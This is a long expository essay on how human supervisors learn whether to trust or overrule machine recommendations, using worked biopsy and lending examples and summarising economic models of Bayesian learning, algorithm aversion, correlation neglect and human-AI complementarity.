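Suppose the sensitive type has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 80%, and the specific type has 60% and 95%. The sensitive type raises many false alarms, so a man it flags has only a 12% risk of cancer if he doesn't concern her. It misses few cancers, so a man it doesn't flag has a risk of under 3% even if he does concern her. She should therefore biopsy only men who are flagged and also concern her. With the specific type, the same two risks are 25% and 16%, so either a flag or her own concern is enough for a biopsy.

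The table shows the cost per case of each rule.

| Type of machine | Doctor alone | Machine alone | Biopsy if both agree | Biopsy if either signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 0.293 | 0.208 | 0.172 | 0.330 |
| Specific | 0.293 | 0.272 | 0.304 | 0.261 |

The supervisor and the machine together do better than either alone if the rule is right, but worse than either if it is wrong. The result depends on whether the supervisor learns the machine's type.

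De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that the supervisor's belief about the machine eventually settles in this setting. If the machine is the sensitive type, she learns the truth. If it is the specific type, she may learn the truth or wrongly become certain that it is the sensitive type. She always makes this mistake when the base rate is below a critical value, which is 8.6% for these accuracies.

At the example's base rate of 10%, the theorem allows either outcome, but the doctor's starting belief nearly determines which one occurs. If she thinks the chance that the machine is the sensitive type is above 8%, she biopsies only flagged men. The sensitive type flags more men with cancer and more men without it, so every biopsy raises her belief that the machine is that type. Finding cancer adds 0.46 to her log-odds, and finding none adds 1.39. She ends up certain that the machine is the sensitive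 type when it is not. Only a doctor who starts below 8% biopsies unflagged men and so can discover how many cancers the machine misses.

The doctor who settles on the wrong type waits for both signals when one should be enough. She misses 52 cancers per thousand men, compared with 20 if she had no machine. By then she neither doubts nor dislikes the machine.

### What the unchecked cases would tell her

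The most serious objection to De Véricourt and Gurkan's main result is their own Proposition 1, which proves that a supervisor who also learns from unchecked cases always finds out whether she has the better or the worse type of machine. When she doesn't act, she learns by considering how likely each type was to make the recommendation she received, given her own opinion of the man.

She could learn which type of machine she has from its alarm rate alone. The better type flags 14% of the men and the worse type 34%, so among 50 patients she should expect about 7 flags from the better machine and 17 from the worse. If she counted only flags and ignored every biopsy result, a better machine would raise her log-odds that it is the better type by about 0.10 per case on average. Her belief would rise from 50% to 95% in about 30 cases.

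This doesn't depend on the figures chosen, because the supervisor hesitates forever only when the machine is the better type and flags fewer cases than the worse type would.

The supervisor in the basic model uses the alarm rate only when it counts against the machine. When she biopsies a flagged man and finds cancer, her log-odds that the machine is the better type rise by 0.305, the sum of two pieces of evidence. The flag subtracts 0.887, because the worse type flags more often. The cancer adds 1.193, because flags from the better type prove right 68% of the time and flags from the worse type only 21%. She counts every flag against the machine but gives it no credit for leaving 86% of men unflagged.

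Suppose she learned the truth only about biopsied men, and judged the machine only by how often its flags proved right, ignoring how often it flagged. Her log-odds would then rise by about 0.07 per case while she followed the better machine. This is a calculation from the example, not one of the published theorems, but it narrows the result considerably, because it shows that overlooking unchecked cases isn't enough to cause the hesitation. She must also treat the checked cases as a random sample of all cases, and a doctor who kept a tally of good and bad alarms might not make that mistake.

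*Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2014) offers a framework for people who learn with a wrong model of their situation that can describe this mistake. In such an equilibrium, a person acts optimally given her belief, and her belief is the one that, among those she considers possible, best fits the data her actions produce. If the doctor is certain that the machine is better, she follows it, and the flagged cases she then sees fit the worse type of machine more closely. If she is certain that it is worse, she follows her own judgment, and the cases fit the better type more closely. Neither certainty is an equilibrium, so her belief keeps moving. For the lender with the worse machine, both certainties are equilibria, so she can settle on either.

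In Theorem 8, the supervisor partly neglects unchecked cases, multiplying the evidence from each by a factor ε between 0 and 1. She is the supervisor of the basic model when ε = 0 and the one who always learns when ε = 1. In the example, while she follows the better machine, the drift of −0.052 from checked cases and the +0.229 from unchecked ones balance at ε = 0.225. If she used only the alarm rate and not her own opinion of the unflagged men, the balance point would be 0.227.

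So the hesitation ends once she gives unchecked cases more than about 23% of their proper weight. At a base rate of 20%, she would need to give them only 8%. The lender needs to give them about 25% to be sure of detecting the worse machine. (The printed formula for this last case uses the better type's frequencies where it should use the worse type's.) The model therefore depends on people neglecting these cases almost completely. Experiments give this some support. Participants in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) adjusted to an adviser's quality only when they learned the right answers. However, those in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (2018) told good advisers from bad without feedback.

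Unchecked cases are also harder to use in practice than Proposition 1 suggests, because the supervisor in the model knows exactly how accurate she is. Gentzkow, Wong and Zhang (2025), in *Ideological Bias and Trust in Information Sources*, model people who judge a source by comparing its reports with their own reasoning. Small biases in that reasoning can produce large differences in whom they trust, and can make them overconfident. A doctor who judged the machine by how often it agreed with her could make the same mistakes. She could avoid this problem by counting flags, but she would have to know what alarm rate to expect from each type.

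### Which assumptions the result needs

The supervisor hesitates endlessly only if some outcomes are missing and she also neglects cases. De Véricourt and Gurkan show that if she saw the true outcome of every case, her belief would converge to the machine's true type. The abstract of their 2022 working paper mentions only the missing outcomes, but the published abstract adds that she updates her belief only when she acts.

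Without the hesitation, she ends up following the better machine in every case, so the pair performs as well as the machine but never better. The sensitive and specific types should give a different result. The sensitive type flags 27.5% of the men and the specific type flags 10.5%, so by the same reasoning, a doctor who counted flags would learn which type she had and combine its advice correctly with her own opinion. Neglect would then be what prevents the pair from doing better than either alone.

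The model also assumes that she knows the two types the machine could be. Learning can still work with more types. *Learning to Trust* (2025) tested software agents that tracked five possible levels of an adviser's reliability. They did about as well as agents that knew the true level.

The problem is bigger if she knows neither the machine's possible accuracies nor the base rate. Suppose she follows a machine and sees 9.5 hits and 4.5 false alarms per hundred men. Cancer could affect 10% of the men, with the machine catching 95% of cases, or it could affect 19%, with the machine catching only half and having a specificity of 94.4%. The first machine is better than she is, and the second is worse. Both flag 14% of the men, so counting flags doesn't tell her which one she has, and neither does biopsying more flagged men.

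If her errors were independent of the machine's, her own opinions of the unflagged men could show whether she or the machine is more accurate. She could measure her accuracy on the flagged men, then use it to estimate how many of the unflagged men had cancer from how many concerned her. That estimate fails if she tends to miss the same cancers as the machine. This suggests that even a supervisor who neglects no cases might never find out which of them is better, though it doesn't prove that she would hesitate forever.

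Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto (2026), in *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part I*, prove a related result for a different decision. Suppose a firm repeatedly chooses an advertising budget and observes its sales. Sales are the sum of a base level, an effect for each unit spent, and random noise. The firm knows neither the base level nor the effect, and it updates its beliefs about both by Bayes' rule, using all its data. It sets each budget to maximise that period's expected profit.

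As the firm's estimates settle, its budget hardly varies, and it cannot tell from sales at a single budget whether the base level is high and the effect small, or the reverse. A small revision of the estimates changes the budget only slightly, and that change yields even less new information. Kaji and colleagues show that for almost every combination of true base level and effect, the firm never learns the two values. Their theorem requires that the budget change smoothly with the firm's beliefs, and that it respond to revisions of the estimated effect even when predicted sales at the current budget stay the same.

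The firm sees the result of every decision and settles on a wrong estimate. The supervisor misses many outcomes, never settles on an estimate, and chooses between only two actions, so the theorem doesn't apply to her directly. But it shows that someone whose choices determine what data she gets can reason correctly from all of it and still never learn the truth.

Dropping the assumption of a constant base rate probably matters less, provided she knows the rate at each point. The drift while she follows the machine is proportional to the numbers of hits and false alarms, so its sign should depend on the average base rate. If that average stayed below 23.6% and her threshold still suited the model throughout, she would probably keep hesitating, though De Véricourt and Gurkan do not prove this for a changing base rate. If the rate changed without her noticing, a rise in flags could mean either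 more cancer or a worse machine. In the example, a low rate of flags would still be evidence against the worse type of machine, because that type flags at least 30% of the men at any base rate.

Qi and Wang note that new AI models often appear within months, so people's learning may not keep up. Even a supervisor who saw every outcome would never be certain for long, because what she had seen of the old version would be weak evidence about the new one. The speed of learning then matters more than where her belief would end up after infinitely many cases. A supervisor who counts flags needs about 30 cases to come close to certainty about a better machine. The neglectful supervisor, in the range where she requires both signals to agree, needs about 140 cases for her log-odds to rise by one.

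Finally, the supervisor never acts just to learn. Random checks can keep her belief from drifting down, but each one would put a man through a biopsy. *Humble Machines* (2022) suggests random checks in hiring, where an employer could let some rejected candidates through and use their later performance to improve the machine. It also describes randomizing the decision only within a band of cases. A comparable policy for the doctor would be to biopsy the unflagged men who concern her. That would take 175 biopsies per thousand patients and find four cancers, whereas about as many random biopsies of unflagged men would find one. Her log-odds would still fall by about 0.007 per case while she otherwise followed the better machine, so she would need to check a few more men at random to stop the decline.

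## Other learning models and the part played by prior beliefs

In the basic model of de Véricourt and Gurkan, a doctor who rejects a better machine later regains confidence in it, because she still sees its recommendations and can compare them with her biopsy results. Many people see a machine's advice only if they ask for it. Economists have known since the 1970s that people in that position can stop learning too early, even if they reason correctly from what they see.

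### When rejecting the machine ends the evidence

Suppose a doctor makes the right decision in 70% of cases and knows it. She can hand a case to a machine, which is right either 80% or 55% of the time, and she later finds out whether it was right. If she decides the case herself, she learns nothing about the machine.

Let b be the probability she gives to the machine being the 80% type. She expects it to be right with probability 0.55 + 0.25b, which exceeds 0.70 when b is above 0.60. If she cares only about the present case, she uses the machine when b is above 0.60 and decides for herself when b is below it.

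A doctor who starts with a belief of 50% expects the machine to be right 67.5% of the time. She never tries it, so her belief stays at 50%. A doctor who starts at 65% expects 71.25% and does try it. If its first decision is wrong, her odds fall by a factor of 0.20/0.45, which lowers her belief to 45%, and she never uses it again. If its first decision is right, her belief rises to 73%, but an error in the second case would lower it to 55% and she would stop using the machine. The machine has to be right in the first two cases before she will keep using it after an error.

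The chance that she permanently gives up a machine of the 80% type is the sum of the probabilities of all the sequences of results that end in rejection.

| Starting belief | Chance of giving up the better machine for good |
|---|---|
| 50% | 100% |
| 65% | 52% |
| 90% | 11% |

If the machine is the 55% type, she is certain to end up not using it, whatever she believed at first. The only lasting mistake she can make is therefore to reject a good machine.

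The early work on this problem concerned prices. Rothschild showed in 1974 that a seller who prices optimally, taking the value of information into account, is not in general certain to discover the true demand for her product. Easley and Kiefer extended the result in 1988 to a wider range of choices. *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies* (Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi, 2010) reviews this work and analyses a seller who knows that one of two demand curves is true. In one of its examples, the chance of a sale at price p is either 1.4 − 0.9p or 0.8 − 0.3p. At a price of 1, both curves give a 50% chance, so seeing whether the customer buys doesn't help her learn which curve is true.

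If the seller always charges the price that maximises her expected profit from the next customer, she charges exactly 1 when she gives the second curve a probability of two-thirds. Her belief can approach that point but cannot jump over it. If she starts below it and the second curve is true, her belief always ends up there. If the first curve is true, the probability of ending up there is

q(1 − s) / (s(1 − q)),

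where q is her starting belief in the second curve and s is the sticking point. That comes to 12.5% for a seller who starts at 20%, and 50% for one who starts at 50%.

In another of their examples, the seller does not get stuck. Her most profitable price jumps from 0.87 to 3.12 as her belief passes 54%, so she never charges the uninformative price of 0.95. She therefore learns something from every sale or refusal and finds the truth quickly.

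### Patience and planned experiments

A doctor who also cared about future cases would try the machine at a belief of 50%. Using it lowers her expected accuracy by 2.5 percentage points per case, so a trial of twenty cases would lose her half a correct decision on average. Suppose she then adopts the machine if it was right at least 15 times. The 80% type passes this test about 80% of the time and the 55% type about 6% of the time. Over the next thousand cases, she would make about 36 more correct decisions on average than if she had never tried it. A trial of a hundred cases would lose her 2.5 correct decisions on average and identify the type more than 99% of the time.

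Patience reduces the risk of stopping too early but doesn't remove it. Suppose the doctor values each case at 99% of the one before. Even if a single trial would reveal the machine's type, she would refuse it once her belief that the machine was the better type fell below about 1.5%, because the likely loss in the present case would outweigh the small chance of a long-term gain. Six errors in a row would lower her belief from 50% to below that level, and even the better machine would make six errors in about one in 16,000 runs of six cases. Since a real trial reveals much less, she would stop sooner.

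*Rationally Biased Learning* (2017) proves a related result for a person who follows the Gittins index strategy, an optimal way to weigh an option's immediate payoff against what can be learned from it. If a bad outcome is sufficiently unlikely, this person either experiments forever and estimates its probability accurately, or stops experimenting while overestimating it. If the bad outcome is an error by the machine, a doctor who has stopped experimenting thinks the machine errs more often than it does.

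A seller who follows a rule that forces her to experiment can lose less profit than a short-sighted one. In simulations by Harrison and colleagues, a seller who always maximised her next expected profit lost about 27 customers' worth of ideal profit over 500 customers, and the loss kept growing. Another seller, who charged a test price of 0.50 whenever her belief came within 0.3 of the sticking point, lost about four customers' worth over 2,000 customers.

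Each time the doctor tries the machine, she hands it a patient even though she expects it to do slightly worse than she would. If it made a recommendation in every case, and she later learned the correct answer whether or not she had followed it, she could score the machine without handing over any patients.

### The hot stove effect

People often avoid whatever first went badly for them, so they never discover that the first results were bad luck. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, call this the hot stove effect. People and organisations seem to dislike risk and resist change, and the paper offers the effect as an alternative to the usual explanations of character or culture.

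The effect also occurs when a learner tries a disappointing option fewer times instead of avoiding it completely. In *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, Denrell (2024) describes a learner who tries an option twice. Its payoffs have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. If her first two payoffs average above zero, she tries it ten more times; otherwise, she tries it only once more. She then estimates the option's value by averaging all her payoffs. Across many such learners, the mean estimate is −0.141 instead of zero, and 58.7% of learners end up with a negative estimate.

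This happens because later results correct a good start more than a bad one. If the first two payoffs average 1, ten more bring the expected overall average down to 1/6. If the first two average −1, one more raises the expected average only to −2/3.

Denrell also proves that a Bayesian who allows for the amount of evidence has no bias on average, but that, with normally distributed payoffs and priors, most such learners still end up with estimates below the average. The example of the doctor who must choose the machine shows how both can be true. Suppose many doctors start out 65% confident that their machine is the better type, and 65% of the machines really are. In the long run, about 31% of the doctors correctly become certain that they have the better machine. The other 69% give up at an average belief of 49%, and 49% of them do have the better machine. The doctors' beliefs are therefore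 accurate on average given what they saw, yet most of them have stopped using the machine, and about a third of all the doctors have rejected a good one.

An observer could easily mistake this for a dislike of algorithms. Kumar, Patel and colleagues (2021) make that argument in *Explaining Algorithm Aversion with Metacognitive Bandits*. In their experiment, 40 people judged the direction of moving dots 240 times. People were right 69% of the time on their first judgement and the AI 81%, close to the doctor's figures. Participants could ask for the AI's advice after answering, but saw how accurate it was only if they asked. Some stopped asking after a few trials.

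Kumar and colleagues then simulated participants who all began with the same beliefs and no bias against AI. Each one asked for advice if an optimistic estimate of the AI's accuracy, minus a small penalty for the time it took, exceeded a similarly optimistic estimate of their own accuracy. Some kept asking throughout, while one received a wrong answer to the first request and never asked again. The simulated participants started with almost no opinion of the AI, so a first mistake affected their opinion strongly. The model also predicts that people will stop asking, even without an early error, if the advice isn't worth the time. Bad early luck could therefore explain why people stopped, but the experiment doesn't show that it was the cause.

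### Learning from a wrong model

In the examples so far, the truth is one of the possibilities the learner considers, and she uses all her evidence correctly. Her belief therefore always settles, though it may settle short of the truth, as when the doctor stops at 45%. If she considers only a few possibilities, she also cannot become certain of a false one. But if her model of the world is wrong, her belief may never settle, or she may become certain of something false.

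Fudenberg, Romanyuk and Strack (2017), in *Active learning with a misspecified prior*, analyse a seller who believes that one of two demand curves is true when neither is. If she can charge only a high price or a low one, she switches between them forever, in the kind of cycle Nyarko had described in 1991. At the high price, the curve that favours it predicts a profit of 1 on their scale, and the other curve predicts −3. The true average is −1.3, which is closer to −3, so she gradually becomes convinced of the other curve and switches to the low price. Her results there gradually convince her of the first curve, and she switches back.

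The seller might also have a middle price at which both curves predict the same profit. A seller who cares only about today's profit charges it whenever her belief is between 25% and 75%. She then learns nothing more, so her belief settles. A sufficiently patient seller avoids the middle price because she expects to gain from finding out which curve is true, and her belief cycles forever. The patient seller earns less, averaging −1.3 compared with −0.3 for the impatient seller.

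The patient seller keeps changing her mind, but this need not make her question her model. Fudenberg and colleagues point out that any sequence of profits she sees is possible under either curve, so she never has to reject both. They also suggest reading the result as a prediction of what happens before she tests her model and abandons it.

The doctor who hesitates forever over a better machine goes through a similar cycle, although her list of possible machines is right.

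A supervisor may also reject a useful machine because the possibilities she considers don't include its true accuracy. Fudenberg and colleagues study a choice between a safe option and a risky one that the person believes has either a high or a low average payoff. If the true average is closer to the low figure, she is certain to give up the risky option eventually. Suppose the doctor who is right 70% of the time thinks the machine is right either 80% or 65% of the time, when the true figure is 72%. Each correct decision adds 0.21 to her log-odds that it is the 80% type, and each error subtracts 0.56. Her log-odds therefore fall by about 0.007 per case on average, so she always ends up rejecting the machine, even though it is more accurate than she is. If she had considered 80% and 55% instead, she might have followed it forever, but she might also have followed a machine that was right only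 69% of the time.

### When the starting belief decides the outcome

Whether the starting belief matters in the long run depends on where her belief can come to rest.

| What the evidence does | Long-run outcome | Effect of the starting belief |
|---|---|---|
| Moves her away from both certainties and never stops | She never settles | None |
| Moves her towards the truth from every belief and never stops | She settles on the truth | Changes only how long it takes |
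| Can stop, or can support a false belief once she holds it | She settles on the truth or on an error | Sets the odds |

The doctor who never stops hesitating belongs in the first row. Fudenberg and colleagues prove for their setting that such a belief eventually reaches every level between 0 and 1, whatever its starting level. A supervisor who gives unchecked cases full weight belongs in the second row. The third row includes the lender who may come to trust a worse machine and the doctor who can learn about the machine only by choosing it.

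If this last doctor starts out confident in the better machine, she is unlikely to give it up. She does so only if her odds against it exceed 2 to 3, which corresponds to a belief of 60%. While she uses the machine, each case may raise or lower those odds, but their expected value after the next case always equals their current value. Since the odds are also never negative, the probability that they ever exceed 2 to 3 is at most their starting value divided by 2/3. For a starting belief b above 60%, this limit is 1.5 × (1 − b)/b, so a doctor who starts at 99% has at most a 1.5% chance of giving up the better machine.

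Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack (2021), in *Limit Points of Endogenous Misspecified Learning*, prove a more general result for people who learn from a wrong model. A belief may lead to evidence that it fits strictly better than the alternatives do, in a sense they define. If so, people with some starting beliefs are almost certain to end up holding it.

Kaji and colleagues model a firm that learns about its advertising. In their model, two firms with the same prior and the same aims can end up with opposite errors, one overconfident and the other underconfident, depending only on the sales they happened to see. But a firm that starts with a narrow enough prior around certain wrong beliefs will very probably stay near them, even though it never ruled out the truth.

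The harmful prior may concern the data the machine learned from rather than its accuracy. *2-Step Agent* (Nyberg, Tugnoli and colleagues, 2026) describes a doctor whose machine predicts that a cancer patient has two months to live. She may conclude that heavy treatment would help if she thinks the machine learned from patients who had received little treatment, but choose palliative care if she thinks they had received the heaviest. In simulations with a prediction model of the correct form and a doctor who reasoned perfectly, a single mistaken prior was enough to make patients' outcomes worse than without the machine, so the pair fell short even of augmentation. The simulated doctor learns from only one prediction, so the result doesn't show whether experience would correct her.

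### Learning from what other people do

A supervisor may also judge a machine by whether her colleagues use it, and she is more likely to hear of those who adopted it than of those who decided against it. Herrera and Hörner (2013) model this kind of one-sided evidence in *Biased Social Learning*. People arrive at random times, each with some private evidence about whether an investment is worthwhile. They see when earlier people invested, but not who declined, how many had the chance, or how the investments turned out.

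These people correctly treat a long period without investments as bad news, although it might only mean that nobody came along. They eventually learn the truth if there is no limit to how strong a person's private evidence can be, but otherwise they may all settle on the wrong choice. Suppose people invest when they think success is at least 50% likely, and the most encouraging private evidence multiplies the odds by four. Once the shared odds of success fall below 1 to 4, nobody invests, whatever their own evidence, so nobody learns any more. The same two conditions apply when everyone sees every decision, so hiding the refusals changes how likely the wrong outcome is but not whether it can happen.

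Biswas (2026), in *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System*, simulates 400 users who repeatedly choose whether to solve a task alone, accept an AI's answer unchecked, or verify it. They find out whether an answer is right only by verifying it. When they accept one unchecked, they still revise their opinion of the AI, but by less and with a bias in its favour. They choose the option that looks best to them, with some randomness.

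Task difficulty and AI quality had the largest effects. With a good AI and hard tasks, users relied on themselves in only 4.5% of the cases where they should have. Learning from one another's experiences made users' beliefs more alike but didn't make them rely on the AI more. But when users became more inclined to accept answers unchecked after seeing others do so, the share of answers they verified fell from 29% to 0.2%. Their average loss from accepting faulty answers rose from 0.30 to 0.52, on a scale where a wrong answer loses 1 point.

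Biswas then tested remedies in a case where the AI was poor, the tasks were hard, and users verified only 4% of answers. When users could see others verifying and were strongly influenced by it, nearly everyone verified. Making verification easier raised the share to only 12%. These figures depend on parameters that Biswas chose rather than fitted to data, so they show what could happen but not how often.

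Whether users started with low or high trust made no difference to the final outcome at any strength of social influence. This is probably because their choices are partly random, so they try all three options now and then and keep getting evidence even after a bad first impression. The results also depend on how a model treats unchecked answers. In Biswas's model, users count them slightly in the AI's favour and come to rely on it too much, whereas the doctor in de Véricourt and Gurkan's model ignores her unchecked cases and overrules a better machine.

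## Models in which the supervisor overrules for other reasons

In the learning models, supervisors overrule the machine because they are unsure how accurate it is. A supervisor who knows its accuracy exactly may still overrule it because she has information about the case that the machine lacks, counts the same evidence twice, has too little time to look closely, or worries about how her decision will look to others.

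The biopsy example applies here too, with a base rate of 10% and a threshold of 15%. The machine's sensitivity and specificity are both 95%, and the doctor now knows this.

### Facts the machine lacks

When this machine leaves a man unflagged, his risk of cancer is 0.6%. To justify a biopsy, the doctor needs evidence that multiplies his odds by about 30. To justify sending a flagged man home, she needs evidence that divides his odds by about 12. In general, she should overrule a missing flag when

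likelihood ratio of her private information > threshold odds / odds after the recommendation.

The likelihood ratio here compares unflagged men who have cancer with unflagged men who don't. The condition doesn't include the doctor's average accuracy. If her concern is right 80% of the time, her likelihood ratio is only 4, so she should follow the machine, as de Véricourt and Gurkan assume.

Suppose instead that her only evidence is a physical examination, whose result the machine never sees. She feels a hard lump in 20% of men with high-grade cancer and in 0.4% of other men, whether or not the machine has flagged them. A lump multiplies the odds of high-grade cancer by 50, which is enough to justify a biopsy. In the table, an unnecessary biopsy counts as 1 and a missed cancer as 5.67, the ratio her threshold implies.

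| Biopsy if | Missed cancers per 1,000 men | Unnecessary biopsies per 1,000 men | Cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| She feels a lump | 80 | 4 | 0.457 |
| The machine flags | 5 | 45 | 0.073 |
| Either | 4 | 48 | 0.071 |

Her decisions alone lead to six times the loss that the machine's do, yet she should overrule it for about four men in every thousand, of whom about 23% have cancer. The gain is small because the machine misses so few cancers, and overruling lowers plain accuracy. However much experience she gains, she should keep overruling as long as the machine has no record of lumps.

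### Conditions for beating both partners

Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, give a general condition for complementarity. They divide cases into types and allow the person's average loss h and the machine's average loss a to differ from type to type. The pair's loss on each type is wh + (1 − w)a, where w is the weight the person puts on her own judgement. Averaged over all cases, this gives

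pair's loss = machine's loss − average of w(a − h).

A person who is worse than the machine on average can therefore improve on it only by relying on herself mostly where she is better. Donahue and her co-authors write the same condition as a covariance,

(H − A) × average of w < Cov(w, a − h),

where H and A are the two average losses. The larger the machine's overall lead, the more closely her reliance on herself has to track her own strengths.

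In their example, doctors grade the severity of a disease from 0 to 5. The doctor is off by 0.75 grades on average and the algorithm by 0.5. There are two equally common types of patient, and each cell lists the figure for type 1 and then type 2.

| Doctor's error | Algorithm's error | Weight on the doctor | Pair's average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00, 0.50 | 0.35, 0.65 | 0.90, 0.10 | 0.79 |
| 1.00, 0.50 | 0.35, 0.65 | 0.25, 0.75 | 0.53 |
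| 1.15, 0.35 | 0.20, 0.80 | 0.25, 0.75 | 0.45 |

In the top row, the doctor trusts herself on the patients she grades badly, and the pair does worse than either partner alone. In the middle row, her trust is better placed, and the pair achieves augmentation. In the bottom row, the weights are the same but both partners' errors are more uneven, and the pair does better than either partner alone.

A doctor who always gives the machine the same weight can therefore never achieve complementarity, and neither can a pair in which one partner is at least as good as the other on every type. Complementarity is still possible when both find the same patients difficult. If the doctor's errors are 1.48 on type 1 and 0.02 on type 2, and the algorithm's are 0.53 and 0.47, both do worse on type 1, but the weights in the bottom row again give an average error of 0.45.

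Donahue and colleagues also prove that, even with complementarity, at least one type of patient must do no better than with the unaided doctor. In the bottom row, the average error for type 2 rises from 0.35 to 0.46 when the doctor starts using the algorithm.

These results assume that the pair's loss on each type lies between the two partners' losses, which rules out gains from combining their evidence. Amin and colleagues describe a disease that affects one person in a thousand. The doctor and the machine each detect 70% of cases and raise false alarms for 1% of healthy people. One flag raises the risk to 6.5%, and two flags raise it to 83%, provided the errors are independent. If treatment required a risk above 50%, neither partner alone would treat anybody, but together they would treat about half of the sick. The doctor therefore adds value without being better than the machine on any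 type of patient.

That gain depends on independence. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, show what can go wrong without it, even if both partners judge their own certainty perfectly. Suppose a doctor and a machine each rate every patient's risk at either 60% or 10%. Both are calibrated, meaning that 60% of the patients each one rates at 60% are ill, as are 10% of those each one rates at 10%. The table shows two invented clinics where this is true.

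| Doctor's estimate | Machine's estimate | Clinic A | Clinic B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 2 healthy | 3 ill |
| 60% | 10% | 3 ill | 2 healthy |
| 10% | 60% | 3 ill | 2 healthy |
| 10% | 10% | 27 healthy | 2 ill, 16 healthy |

A natural rule is to average the two estimates and treat patients whose average is above 50%. This rule is right for 92% of patients in clinic B, where either partner alone is right for 84%, but for only 77% in clinic A, where either alone is right for 86%. The best rule in clinic A is to treat exactly the patients on whom the two disagree, which is right every time. The doctor can't tell from the estimates alone which clinic she is working in.

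Peng and his co-authors prove that for every fixed rule for turning calibrated probabilities into decisions, there is a clinic like A, where the rule does worse than the less accurate partner. The only exceptions are rules that always defer to the same partner, or that do so unless another partner is certain. A partner who is 95% sure doesn't count as certain, because that figure may be wrong for the cases in which the other partner disagrees. The theorem is about what a rule can guarantee, measured by plain accuracy, so it doesn't imply that combining usually fails.

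A pair can regain its guarantee if the partners' errors are independent, or if it has records of outcomes both when the partners agreed and when they disagreed. Peng and colleagues also suggest letting one partner decide and the other correct only obvious errors. Records can be hard to collect. If treatment is the only way to find out who was ill, a doctor who treats only when both estimates are 60% never learns the outcomes in the two middle rows, which are the ones she needs.

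### Counting shared evidence twice

Correlation neglect can also lead a doctor to overrule the machine. Suppose the machine puts a man's risk of cancer at 8% after using a blood test that triples his odds, and the doctor triples the odds again for the same test. That raises her estimate to 21%, above her threshold for a biopsy, so she orders one he doesn't need. Experimenters have measured this mistake among radiologists.

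Amin and colleagues analyse a person who knows how accurate she and the machine are but treats their evidence as independent. She estimates a quantity, such as the severity of a disease, and her loss is the squared error. They show that

gain from the machine = value of its added information − penalty for misusing it.

The value of the added information is how much the machine's advice would improve the estimates of a perfect reasoner who already knew what the person knows. The penalty measures how far the person's estimates are from that reasoner's. If the penalty is larger than the value, the machine makes the person's estimates worse.

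Both terms depend on the overlap λ, the share of the machine's evidence that the person already has. Let τ₀, τH and τA be the precision of the prior, the person's evidence and the machine's evidence. Precision is one divided by the variance, so higher is better. The losses are

person alone: 1/(τ₀ + τH)

machine alone: 1/(τ₀ + τA)

pair: 1/T + 2λτA/T², where T = τ₀ + τH + τA.

The first term of the pair's loss is the loss she would have if the evidence really were independent, and the second is the loss added by the overlap.

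Take τ₀ = τH = 1, so that the supervisor's loss without the machine is 0.5. Suppose the machine's precision is half of hers and she already knows two-thirds of its evidence. A perfect reasoner would use the machine to cut the loss by 0.017. If she counts the shared evidence twice, she adds 0.024 to that reduced loss, which brings it to 0.507, and she would do better without the machine.

The effect of improving the machine depends on the overlap. The table shows the precision the machine needs, relative to a person's precision of 1.

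| Overlap | The machine helps her above | The machine alone is best above |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 0 | 1.55 |
| 67% | 0.68 | 1.10 |
| 85% | never | 1.00 |

At 45% overlap, even a weak machine helps her, and the pair beats both partners until the machine becomes about one and a half times as precise as she is. At 67%, a weak machine harms her, a middling one produces complementarity, and a strong one should decide alone. At 85%, there is no such middle stage. The best arrangement switches from the person alone to the machine alone as soon as the machine overtakes her. (By the formula, the machine would help her above a precision of 1.4, but with 85% overlap it cannot exceed 1.18, because the shared evidence would then be more than all the evidence she has.)

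### Whether automation eventually wins

Amin and colleagues conclude that automation is inevitable if machines keep improving and people's use of them does not. They prove that the machine does better alone above a certain level of precision, but they don't prove that a machine will reach that level.

The required precision depends heavily on the overlap. At 5% overlap, with the same prior and person, the machine would need almost eleven times her precision. With no overlap, she is right to assume independence, and by their formulas the pair beats the machine at every level of precision.

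The machine's precision is also limited by the information available to it. Suppose the person has 10% of all the relevant information and the machine can use at most 40%, with a tenth of its evidence overlapping hers. Its precision can then rise to four times hers, but it would need to reach 5.7 times hers to do better alone than the pair. At its limit, the machine has a loss of 0.200 and the pair has a loss of 0.189. New sensors or better records would raise the limit, though they could also change the overlap.

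The other condition is that people don't learn. Someone who combined the evidence correctly would never do worse than the machine, however precise the machine was. A person who saw the outcomes could also notice that her errors were larger than she expected. At 67% overlap and equal precision, for example, she expects an average squared error of 0.33 and gets 0.48. Amin and colleagues leave this kind of learning to later work.

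The claim is therefore most convincing for tasks in which the machine can eventually use nearly everything the person knows, because even a perfect supervisor would then have little to add. If the supervisor has information that no record contains, the model gives no reason to expect automation to do better. It does suggest training machines to predict what people miss, which would reduce the overlap.

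### Too little time to look

A supervisor who reasons correctly may still overrule the machine because examining a case closely takes effort. *Human and Machine* (Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt, 2024) models this with rational inattention, an economic theory in which people choose how carefully to examine a case, and each reduction in their uncertainty takes more effort. In the model, the supervisor gets the machine's findings without effort, and they are accurate but may be incomplete.

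In their basic model, every right decision is worth 1. If c is the cost of attention, a doctor who examines a patient makes the right decision with probability

e^(1/c) / (1 + e^(1/c)).

Suppose c is 0.72, which makes this 80%. She then examines only patients whose risk is between 20% and 80%. Outside that range, she would be right at least as often if she skipped the examination and chose the more likely answer.

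Out of 1,000 patients, 100 are ill. Without a machine, each patient has a 10% risk, so the doctor examines nobody and treats nobody. A machine rules out the illness with certainty for 750 healthy patients. The other 250 then have a 40% risk, which makes them worth examining. The formulas of Boyacı and colleagues give the following results.

| | Without the machine | With the machine |
|---|---|---|
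| Patients she examines | 0 | 250 |
| Ill patients missed | 100 | 33 |
| Healthy patients treated | 0 | 17 |
| Right decisions | 900 | 950 |

The machine halves her errors, but it also creates a kind of error she never made before and gives her more work. ESMT Berlin's *Workplace machine learning improves accuracy, but increases human's workload, too* (2023) describes the same effects for a doctor who has little time and sees few sick patients, which is when a hospital might be most tempted to buy a machine to save effort. In this example, the machine would save effort only for a doctor with enough time to be right in about 95% of the cases she examined.

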